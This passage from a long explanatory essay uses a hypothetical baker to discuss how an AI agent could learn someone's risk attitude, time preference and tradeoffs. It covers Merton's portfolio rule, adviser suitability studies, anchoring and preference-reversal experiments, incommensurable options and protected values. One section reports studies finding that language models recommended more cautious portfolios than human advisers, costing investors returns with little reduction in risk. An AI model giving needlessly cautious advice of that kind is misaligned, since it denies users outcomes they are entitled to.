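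A reviewer could check the combined effects, but would need to know many of the things the owner cares about, and dividing the goal was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Like the employees in Herd's examples, though, the reviewer could flag a problem with only a list of those things, without knowing how much of one the owner would trade for another. The owner could do this review herself if the agents listed their changes by the people and things affected instead of by subtask. She would then see the three changes that affect the head baker together.

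## Risk and time preference in managing savings for ten years

An agent can affect much less through the baker's savings than through her shop, and economists have worked out fairly precisely what someone managing those savings would need to know about her. Suppose she has €100,000, which the agent can divide between a safe account that pays 2% a year and a stock fund that returns 5 percentage points more on average. The fund's *volatility*, the standard deviation of its yearly return, is 18%, so it loses at least a tenth of its value in about one year out of six.

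### Every split between stocks and cash assumes an attitude to risk

Putting more of the money in stocks raises both the expected return and its variance, which is the volatility squared. *Risk aversion* measures how much expected return the baker would give up to reduce the variance, so it is a tradeoff rate like her price for an hour's work. If her risk aversion is γ and she holds a share *w* of her savings in stocks, a year of investing is worth roughly this much to her:

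2% + 5% × *w* − ½ × γ × 0.0324 × *w*²

The figure 0.0324 is the variance, 18% squared. The value is highest when

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

The economist Robert Merton derived this rule in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty* (1969) for an investor who feels the same about losing 10% of her money however rich she is. The table applies it to four bakers. The second column shows what each would pay to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing €10,000.

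| Risk aversion | Would pay to avoid the gamble | Share in stocks | Median after ten years | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €500 | 154% | €180,000 | €42,000 |
| 2 | €1,000 | 77% | €163,000 | €79,000 |
| 5 | €2,400 | 31% | €140,000 | €105,000 |
| 10 | €4,400 | 15% | €131,000 | €114,000 |

(A share of 154% means borrowing €54,000 at 2% and investing that as well. The last two columns assume lognormal returns and an agent that keeps the share constant, and they ignore tax, fees and inflation.)

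No row is best for everyone. An agent can't avoid the choice by picking a middle option, because putting half in stocks is right only for a baker whose risk aversion is about 3.1. Keeping everything in the safe account is right only for someone who would refuse any risk, however well it paid. The choice also depends on the returns the agent expects. If it expects stocks to return only 3 points more than the safe account, putting half in stocks suits a risk aversion of about 1.9 instead.

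A rough estimate of risk aversion is good enough, though. If the baker's is 5 and the agent uses the right share, the investment is worth as much to her as a certain €132,000 in ten years. If the agent thinks her risk aversion is 4, she loses only about €600 of that value. If the agent thinks it is 2, the investment is worth €111,000 to her, less than the €122,000 she would have had from the safe account.

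### Why a longer horizon need not change the share

The yearly value above is the same every year, so the best share for one year is also the best for ten. According to The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019), Merton and Paul Samuelson published this result in two papers in August 1969. The result contradicted the common belief that young people should hold more stocks because time makes stocks less risky.

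The belief is half right. With 77% in stocks, the chance that the baker has less than she started with falls from 36% after one year to 13% after ten, but the amount she can lose grows. In the worst case out of a hundred, she has €76,000 left after one year and €59,000 after ten. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* points out that insurance against falling share prices costs more for a long period than for a short one.

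The result holds only if her attitude to risk never changes and nobody can predict stock prices. If prices tended to recover after a fall, she would have more reason to hold stocks for ten years than for one. The standard derivation, set out in *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, also assumes that the investor has no income from work, which is false for nearly everyone who is still saving.

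### The portfolio that grows fastest

An agent that grows the savings by choosing whatever grows fastest in the long run is still making an assumption about risk, because maximising long-run growth is the same as having a risk aversion of 1. John Kelly worked out how to maximise long-run growth in 1956. For a bet that pays even money, the *Kelly rule* is to stake a share of one's wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so if the chance of winning is 60%, the stake is 20%. For the baker's savings, the Kelly rule is the first row of the table.

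Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, lists the Kelly rule's advantages, which include the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach a large, distant goal. Its disadvantages include enormous stakes on very favourable short-term bets. A Kelly investor with a 99% chance of winning an even-money bet would stake 98% of her wealth.

Samuelson accepted that over a long enough period, the Kelly investor will almost certainly end up richer than someone following a different fixed rule. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he denied that this makes the rule right for everyone, however long they invest. He objected that the near-certainty of ending up ahead doesn't show how bad the remaining cases are.

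The baker's figures support his argument. After thirty years, the Kelly portfolio has a 73% chance of beating the one with 31% in stocks, and its median value is about €580,000. But if her risk aversion is 5, she would value the Kelly portfolio at only €38,000 after ten years and under €6,000 after thirty, because the rare near-total losses outweigh everything else. Few cautious people would value it that low over thirty years. If an agent measured her risk aversion with a €10,000 gamble, the result may not hold when she could lose nearly everything she owns.

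### A sum she can't afford to lose

It may be easier to ask the baker directly which losses she fears most. Suppose she must have €80,000 in ten years to pay off the loan on her house. A person who would do almost anything to keep their wealth above some level is *ruin-averse*, and the agent can treat that level, here €80,000, as a floor.

To be sure of €80,000, the agent must put about €65,500 in the safe account today. That leaves €34,500 to invest according to her ordinary risk aversion. If her risk aversion is 2, the agent puts 77% of the €34,500 in stocks, which is 27% of her total savings. If she had started with €300,000 and had the same floor and risk aversion, the agent would have put 60% of her savings in stocks. As The Economist says, it is rational to take more risk when the bad extreme is far away. Merton (1971) solved the investment problem for a wider family of preferences,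 called HARA, that can include such a floor.

With a floor, the agent has to keep adjusting the share of savings in stocks. If the savings fell to €80,000 soon after she started, only €14,500 would be left above the cost of the floor, and the agent should cut the share in stocks to 14%. If most of the savings were in stocks, a sudden crash could still take her below the floor before the agent could sell.

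### When she wants the money

Two bakers with the same risk aversion may want to spend their savings at different times. Samuelson's model, as set out in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming* (Toda, 2017), represents this preference with a discount factor, which is separate from risk aversion. With a discount factor of 0.98 a year, the satisfaction from spending in ten years counts 82% as much as it would now, and with 0.90 it counts 35% as much.

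If both bakers had a risk aversion of 2 and used only the safe account, the patient one would spend about the same amount every year. The impatient one would spend more at first, and after ten years would spend about a third less than at the start. In this model, the discount factor doesn't affect the share in stocks. An agent that knew only the impatient baker's risk aversion could therefore choose the right share in stocks and still make her save far too much.

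Many people also have *present bias*, meaning they give extra weight to what they can have now. Suppose the baker counts anything in the future at 70% of its value, however near or far it is. If the agent asks her in June whether she would rather spend €1,000 next January or €1,200 the January after, she chooses the €1,200. When January comes, the €1,200 is still a year away and counts as only €840, so she asks for the €1,000.

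Even if the agent learned her tradeoff rates more precisely, it wouldn't know which of these choices to follow, since she sincerely made both. She could decide between them in advance, for example by having the agent wait a month before paying out any withdrawal over €500 unless an oven has failed. The agent would then need to know her rule for such conflicts as well as her preferences.

### Wages, health, dependants and planned spending

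Most people's wealth includes their future earnings, which don't appear in their savings account. Suppose the baker's risk aversion is 5, and she has €100,000 in savings and a secure job in someone else's bakery that will pay her the equivalent of €200,000 today over the rest of her working life. Her total wealth is €300,000, and 31% of that is about €93,000. She should therefore put 93% of her savings in stocks, because her wages already give her plenty of safe wealth.

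If she owns the bakery, and its profits rise and fall as sharply as the stock fund, her future earnings already expose her to more than twice the risk she wants, so she should hold no stocks. Her risk aversion and horizon are the same in both cases, but the best share of stocks differs by 93 percentage points.

Earnings also explain why it often makes sense to hold fewer stocks with age. As the employee nears retirement, she has less safe wealth in the form of future wages, so her best share in stocks falls from 93% towards 31%. The shorter horizon itself doesn't cause the change.

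Other parts of her life also affect the share. If stocks fall, a healthy baker can work two years longer, but one with a bad back may not be able to, so poor health is a reason for caution even if her attitude to risk hasn't changed. Children who depend on her may raise the floor. If she plans to spend €30,000 on an oven in three years, the agent should probably keep that money in the safe account, whatever it does with the rest.

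Most of these are facts an agent could get from her accounts and medical records. But some depend on what she values outside her savings, such as how long she wants to keep baking or how much she would give up to send her son to university. The agent can usually work from a summary of those values, such as a floor, a date or a planned expense, without learning how she weighs them against each other.

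### What advisers have to ask

Financial regulators require something similar of human advisers, whose advice must fit the client under *suitability* rules. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, describe a suitable recommendation as one that reflects the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash together. The rules therefore cover both the client's willingness to take risk, which she can state, and her capacity to bear it, which depends on her circumstances.

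Canadian advisers collect much of this on "Know Your Client" forms, which cover risk tolerance, time horizon, financial knowledge, income and net worth. Some advisers and clients go further and write an *investment policy statement*, which records what the money is for and how the adviser may manage it. It usually includes the return the client needs, the risk she accepts, when she will need cash, her tax position and any unusual circumstances. It also sets a target percentage of the portfolio for each kind of investment and a schedule for the adviser to review these targets.

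The baker's instructions might fit on a page. She could tell the agent to keep €15,000 in cash for emergencies, aim for €80,000 or more in ten years, hold between 25% and 35% in stocks, and avoid companies that her customers boycott. She might also ask for a review every January, and if she fell ill or sold the shop. This would turn "manage my savings" into something close to a bounded task. The instructions would hardly cover outcomes far from her present situation, except that the agent should come back to her if one looks likely.

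### Portfolios that follow the adviser

Advisers can collect this information without making much use of it. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, examined the records of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. On average, clients who reported the least risk tolerance held about 40% of their portfolios in stocks, and those who reported the most held 80%. But risk tolerance, age, horizon, income and the other recorded traits together explained only 12% of the variation in the share of their portfolios that clients held in stocks. The identity of the adviser explained 22% on its own, and the client traits and adviser together explained 30%.

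Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients choose advisers who think as they do, which would make the adviser's identity partly a proxy for the client's own views. They looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held.

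In an earlier version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) found that advisers' own portfolios, where visible, were by far the strongest predictor of what their clients held. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) found that most advisers invest their own money much as they invest their clients', including in expensive funds that do them no good. These advisers seem to be trying to help while holding mistaken beliefs about markets and perhaps following their own preferences instead of the client's.

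The pattern continues after retirement. *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 37,000 Canadian retirees with advisers. The retirees' recorded traits explained 7.1% of the variation in the share of their portfolios held in stocks, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 36%. Even after age 80, these retirees held 60–70% of their portfolios in stocks, about twice the share of retirees without advisers.

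That isn't necessarily too much. In Cole and colleagues' model, a risk aversion of 5 fits those portfolios, although Merton's rule with the baker's figures gives only 31% for the same risk aversion. The model's retirees have safe pensions and fairly modest savings, and stocks pay a historically high premium. So an adviser who treats most clients alike may still suit many of them if their pensions are similar.

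Questionnaire answers predict behaviour less well when no adviser turns them into a portfolio. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a large US household survey that asks people to rate their willingness to take financial risk from 0 to 10. With other facts about the household held constant, each extra point was associated with only 0.9 percentage points more in stocks. For a sample of 100 households, this implied a stock share of 26% at the bottom of the scale and 37% at the top. This may be partly because people rarely rearrange their savings, but it is also because the answers are unreliable. In another survey, which offered only four possible answers, 41% of people gave a different one two years later.

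### The risk attitudes of language models

More than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked an AI system for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan (2026). If they don't mention their attitude to risk, the model has to assume one. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three older models a broker's questionnaire 100 times each, telling them only to answer as an individual investor. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive and varied most between attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro was moderate and almost perfectly consistent, and Llama 3.1 was slightly more cautious.

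In other comparisons, models tended to be more cautious than people. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to predict people's choices between lotteries, and both predicted more cautious choices than people made. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in a newer study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. Over 20 years, this could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested, though human advisers' fees cancelled much of their advantage. The models' extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, so even a client willing to give up returns for safety may have gained little from it.

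Models do adjust when a client describes herself. The three old models scored around 10 on the risk scale when Cho and colleagues told them to be risk-averse, and in the high 30s when told to be risk-seeking. Newer models may rely too much on a client's stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and worked out which details best predicted the models' portfolios. For most models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The weight was spread more evenly for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four.

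Bakshi and colleagues tested seven current models on 800 real households, changing only the answer to the risk question from the one a person gave in 2007 to the one the same person gave in 2009. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Under Merton's rule, a change of about that size, from 31% to 60% in stocks, means cutting the client's risk aversion from 5 to about 2.6. They also cite a study by Rumpf and others in which a language model reacted to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. Human advisers therefore seem to give clients' answers too little weight, though the models may rely too heavily on a single answer.

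Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made them move everyone towards the middle, so that clients who had refused all risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, the client's answer had moved one step since last time, and the model asked about the change. If the client said it was a mistake, the recommendation was 1.9 points from where it would have been without the mistake, compared with 33.5 points when the model didn't ask. If the client said she meant it, the models still followed her new answer. Real clients will reply less clearly than the scripted one, but a single question evidently gave the models information that a general warning could not.

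Good financial advice over a lifetime depends on more than a person's answer to a question about risk. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice, gave these to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies. The advice moved them towards what economic theory recommends, with larger emergency savings and a share of stocks that fell with age. But the recommended stock shares differed between men and women, and two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what they had written. According to MIT Sloan, the models did less well at adjusting to shocks such as unemployment, and let portfolios drift instead of restoring the intended shares. An agent managing savings for ten years would have to adjust to shocks and rebalance well without waiting for a new request.

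### Funds that need only a retirement year

Target-date funds seem to show that long-term savings can be managed with almost no knowledge of the saver's values. The saver picks the fund for the year she expects to retire, and the managers gradually move everyone's money from stocks to bonds. One Canadian series that Foerster and colleagues used for comparison held 85% in stocks until age 35, then reduced this in a nearly straight line to 40% at 65. According to Cole and colleagues, US target-date funds held almost $6 trillion in 2021, about 22% of all the money in US mutual funds.

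The size of target-date funds is weak evidence that they suit people, because many employers make them the default and employees tend to stay with defaults. A better argument for them is that a moderately wrong allocation costs less than advice. Suppose the baker is 55, has no other wealth and has a risk aversion of 5. The fund would hold 55% in stocks when she should have 31%. By the formula above, the difference would cost her the equivalent of about 0.5% of her savings a year. Foerster and colleagues found that clients with advisers paid about 1.5% a year more than they would have paid for a target-date fund, so an adviser would have cost her more than the wrong allocation even if he had learned her risk aversion perfectly.

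For a baker whose risk aversion is 10, the same fund would cost the equivalent of about 2.5% a year, and she would be better off with the safe account. People far from the average therefore gain more from telling someone about themselves. An AI agent could also change the comparison, since it can ask a client a few questions with almost no effort.

The funds need so little information partly because their managers make so few of the saver's decisions. The saver, her employer and the government decide how much she saves, whether she pays off her loan first, and whether she takes money out for an oven. She can also usually move her money to another fund if she dislikes the result. As with the standing flour order, the long horizon doesn't require much knowledge of the person's values, even though her retirement is at stake. The baker's instruction to "manage my savings" hands over several of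 those other decisions too, and an agent can't make them from her retirement year alone.

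## Experiments on whether people have stable tradeoffs to discover

An agent that asks the baker how much risk she will accept, or what an hour of her time is worth, assumes that she already has an answer. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by asking people for the same preference in two different ways. If a person has a settled tradeoff rate, both ways should give the same rate.

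### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

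Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

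That experiment involved no real money. In a smaller one, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. In a published interview, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times and always priced it at 400 points, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were fairly steady within each method, but he favored the safer bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing.

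Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. Of the two amounts at stake, only the possible win affected people's prices, and only the possible loss affected their choices. Reversals were less common in this experiment, which asked for buying prices instead of selling prices.

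In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that patrons of a Las Vegas casino showed the same reversals as students. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method. Paying people according to their answers seemed to make reversals more common, although that conclusion depends on a disputed way of measuring them.

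### A number that moves every price

The price a person will pay for something can also depend on an unrelated number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The number, called an *anchor*, influenced how much students would pay for both the keyboard and a cordless trackball, yet more than 95% of them valued the keyboard more.

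The students may have been unsure how good the products were. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second noise, then say how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Before naming an amount, one group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another group considered 50 cents. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in nearly the same proportions, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*, because people's answers were consistent with each other but depended on an arbitrary starting point.

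The first amount people considered had the most influence on the prices they later asked for. In another experiment, 44 people considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn as payment for hearing three different noises, either in that order or in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three amounts, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues think people start with only a range of acceptable prices, make a partly arbitrary first decision within it, and then keep later decisions consistent with the first.

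Later research suggests that the original effects were unusually large. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, combined 53 studies of people's buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early work. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers anchoring more broadly and finds a large effect, even after allowing for unpublished studies that found none, but the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number. The two reviews disagree on whether paying people for careful answers reduces anchoring.

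Researchers can disagree about whether a replication has failed. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, presented new evidence as a reason for caution about earlier results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with the original results. An agent would seldom use a random number. If it asked the baker whether she would work Sundays for €200, she might reasonably take €200 as a hint about the going rate. Maniadis found stronger effects with anchors that weren't random.

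### Paying more for less dinnerware

People were fairly good at ranking the keyboard and trackball, so an agent might do better to ask the baker for comparisons instead of prices. But her ranking can depend on whether she sees the options together. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students how much they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones.

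| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee argues that people who judge an option alone give most weight to features that are easy to evaluate, even when other features matter more. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but they can easily tell that broken cups are bad. Seeing both sets makes the number of intact pieces easy to evaluate too.

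A preregistered replication of three of Hsee's studies, with 403 participants, again found that people who saw only the worse option tended to value it more than people who saw only the better option valued theirs. According to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the effect was larger than the original in one study and smaller in the other two. The evidence that people prefer the better option when they see both was weaker.

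Showing the baker two plans side by side would therefore help her notice that one includes more free time, but it would not necessarily help her predict how she will feel, because she will live with only one. Hsee suggests that judging options separately often predicts later experience better than comparing them. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* describes a replication in which people who compared sales of 80 and 160 books side by side overestimated the effect on happiness. They did not exaggerate differences in kind in the same way, so the problem may be worse when the baker chooses between two profit figures than when she chooses between a second shop and a free Sunday.

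Some well-known effects of wording have not held up. In a 1993 study, people seemed to choose an option when asked which one to take, and reject the same option when asked which one to give up. *Accentuation and compatibility* repeated the study's eight problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed a similar effect, two showed the opposite and four showed none.

### Two careful agents and two different answers

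Paul Slovic concluded from results like these that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than recalling ones they already had. A *constructed preference* can still reflect the person's real concerns, but the form of the question affects which concerns come to mind and how much weight they get.

Suppose one agent begins by asking the baker whether she would work an extra hour for €15, and another begins with €60. The first learns the rates used earlier, where *h* extra hours a week cost her 30*h* + 1.5*h*² euros. The second gets answers that are all 50% higher, about the same gap as in the experiment with noise. Both agents now consider work that pays €50 an hour.

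| Work on offer | Cost to her, first agent | Cost to her, second agent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | €66 | €99 | €100 |
| 10 hours | €450 | €675 | €500 |
| 40 hours | €3,600 | €5,400 | €2,000 |

Both agents accept the two hours and refuse the forty, but they disagree about the ten. Neither misheard her, and checking her answers for consistency would not reveal the difference because each set is consistent. If she has no more exact rate than this, it is hard to say which agent is wrong.

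An agent could ask the same question in several ways and treat the answers as a range, which would settle all but the close decisions. Asking her again about the ten hours might only produce another constructed answer, so they would both probably learn more from a trial month.

The baker might not know whether she would want to be paid for something or would pay to do it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* questions whether people always know if a familiar experience is pleasant. If an agent offers her €50 to teach a Saturday baking class, she may come to see the class as work, but if the agent asks what she would pay to use a teaching kitchen, she may see the same class as a hobby.

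### Preferences that people discover with practice

Plott later proposed a more hopeful explanation, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He suggested that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive, and laboratory experiments collect many such answers.

Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested repetition, feedback, incentives and markets together, and Collins and James note that they reduced the reversals. Explanation also helped in Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette experiment, where the experimenters interviewed 11 of the students about their inconsistent answers and 6 changed at least one after a little persuasion.

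Three more changed their answers only after the experimenters described a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. The student who priced the long shot at 550 points could buy it for that amount, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points each time he made these trades. Two students refused to change their answers even after hearing this, and insisted that the answers reflected how they felt.

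But people can become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. The interviewers became more directive as they went on, so some students may have constructed a new answer to satisfy them. Markets can have a similar effect. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which 53 people, in groups of six to eight, competed to be paid for listening to the noise. Bids within a group moved closer together over nine rounds, but they stayed higher in groups that had started with a higher anchor. People in those groups earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents in the others. If practice had uncovered an existing preference, the two sets of groups should have moved towards the same price.

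Defenders of Plott's view could answer that nine rounds gave people plenty of experience with the noise but little feedback on whether they had set a bad price. A baker who charges too little for a wedding cake realizes it when she is working on it at five in the morning, and she can charge more next time. After ten years and hundreds of such decisions, she may know fairly well what an extra hour in an ordinary week is worth to her.

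Her largest decisions offer hardly any such practice. She may sell a second shop once, retire once and see one son grow up. The results arrive years later, when her health, the local economy and her wishes may also have changed, and she never sees how the other choice would have turned out. Feedback on savings is also poor, because a good outcome may be due to luck. She can practise parts of a large decision, for example by working 45 hours a week for two months or hiring a temporary manager, but two months of longer hours won't teach her what ten years of them would be like.

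### When neither life is better

Practice would not help if some goods had no exact tradeoff rate. Suppose the baker is choosing between keeping her shop and selling it to teach baking at a college. The *small-improvement argument* goes as follows:

1. After careful thought, she judges that neither life is better than the other.
2. Teaching with an extra €500 a year would be better than teaching without it.
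3. If the shop and the original teaching job were exactly equally good, the better-paid job would be better than the shop.
4. But she still judges that neither the shop nor the better-paid job is better.
5. So the shop and the original job were not equally good, even though neither was better.

The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as a sign that the two options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better, nor are they equal. In his view, reasons can make both lives worth choosing without ranking them, so she can reasonably choose either.

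Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks such options are still comparable. She imagines a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If the sculptor improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, it seems odd that any one step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative, Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*.

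Critics of the argument often reject its first step. One life may be better for the baker without her knowing which, in which case a trial term at the college could help. Or "better" may be vague in such cases, as "tall" is for someone of average height, a view the philosopher John Broome has defended. More information might then never settle which life is better.

The experiments can't show which of these views is right, because an anchor could sway either a person who has no exact rate or one who has a rate but can't recall it. The answer affects how long an agent should keep looking. If the baker is ignorant, the agent should help her learn more. If the lives are incommensurable or on a par, it should let her choose and not treat an extra €500 as a reason to choose for her.

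### Doing without a single scale

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no utility function can represent the baker's judgments in steps 1, 2 and 4 together. An agent that infers a utility function from her choices will assign her an exact tradeoff rate, even if she doesn't have one.

This is one reason Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose a different target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They also argue that a list of preferences loses much of the meaning of people's values. If the baker refuses frozen dough, the agent can record a preference for fresh dough, but she may have refused because selling bread made from it as her own would be dishonest. An agent that understood this reason could infer that she might accept frozen dough if the bread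 were clearly labeled, which it could not infer from how much more she would pay for fresh dough.

The role standards they propose instead would let an assistant respect gaps in the baker's preferences. It could describe the two lives, explain what each would rule out, and wait for the baker to decide.

Defenders of expected utility theory usually object to such gaps with another money pump. The baker could give up the better-paid teaching job for the shop, since neither is better, and later give up the shop for the original teaching job for the same reason. She would have lost €500 a year through two choices that each seemed acceptable. One reply is that she can adopt a rule never to accept an option worse than one she has already given up. An agent could keep the record this rule requires, so avoiding the loss doesn't require an exact rate.

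A practical objection that is harder to answer is that role standards still leave the agent with close tradeoffs, and it must settle some of them if the baker has told it to get on with the work. If it opens the bakery on Sundays for an extra €250, it treats that sum as enough, whatever it believes about incommensurability. The people who negotiate the standards may also construct their views as they discuss them, so the first draft could anchor those views.

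### From a noise in headphones to a second shop

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour or two, used students and involved a few dollars. Ariely and colleagues chose the noise partly because it has no market price, which people ordinarily use as a guide. Even so, their participants knew exactly what they were pricing and had money at stake. If they had no fixed price for 30 seconds of noise, an agent shouldn't assume that a baker has one for ten years of longer hours. Ariely and colleagues suspect that wage earners don't have a good idea what their time is worth either.

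But unstable prices don't imply that the baker's larger aims are unstable. In an experiment with 90 students, the anchor changed the average payment they wanted for enduring the noise by more than $2, but it had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The baker might similarly be sure that she wants to keep the bakery open until her son finishes school, and wants this more than a second shop, without having a settled dollar value for either. Leaving money out of a question doesn't always prevent this effect, though. The anchor also changed how 59 people traded off enduring the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade.

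An experiment can't have the same baker live both lives and then ask her which was better. But an agent can gather some evidence by asking her about a large decision in different ways and on different days, without suggesting a figure. If she turns down the second shop when she considers it alone, when she compares it with her present life, and when she names the profit she would need, the agent has good reason to turn it down, even if it never learns how much she values her Sundays.

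## Experiments on tradeoffs that people refuse to make

The baker won't put a price on some things, however the agent asks. Suppose she makes cakes for customers with severe nut allergies, and the agent calculates that skipping a thorough cleaning of the mixer would save €20 a cake. She would immediately refuse to skip it. If the agent then asked how much money would make it worth seriously harming a customer, she would probably take offence.

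A *protected value* is one that a person says they would not trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of someone with a protected value for forests, who will say she shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if her purchase wouldn't affect any forest.

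If a person refuses to trade away a value at all, her tradeoff rate is infinite in economic terms, so the agent has no number to learn. Refusing may also make decisions easier for her. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found that when a choice involved such values, how difficult it seemed and how bad people felt about it followed different patterns. The agent must still know which values she protects and how much risk to them she will accept.

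### What people will and won't exchange for money

*Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) defines a *taboo tradeoff* as a comparison or transaction, such as paying for a friendship, that violates deeply held intuitions about certain relationships and the values that come from them. A *routine tradeoff* exchanges money for things people ordinarily buy and sell, such as flour. In a *tragic tradeoff*, both sides are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

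The same exchange can be routine in one setting and taboo in another. Fiske and Tetlock report that neighbours in much of rural Burkina Faso will help build a house for free but would be insulted by an offer of payment, although the same people work for wages elsewhere. The direction of the exchange also matters. Americans are happy to buy a birthday present for someone else but disapprove of selling one they have received.

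In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked students from campus political groups about five routine exchanges and nine that American law forbade or restricted, including the sale of votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine exchanges and 4.48 for the others. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of the exchanges, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones. An agent could therefore guess from general knowledge that most bakers won't sell a kidney, but it couldn't guess whether a particular baker would sell her grandmother's recipes to a supermarket.

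### A hospital administrator with a million dollars

In their second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, or use the money for better equipment and higher salaries to attract doctors. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The researchers also varied which option he chose, and whether he decided quickly and easily or after long, difficult thought.

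When Robert was choosing between Johnny and the money, average outrage was 2.45 if he saved Johnny and 5.41 if he didn't. When he was choosing between the boys, it hardly mattered which one he saved (3.72 for Johnny and 3.81 for the other boy). The effect of his deliberation depended on the kind of tradeoff:

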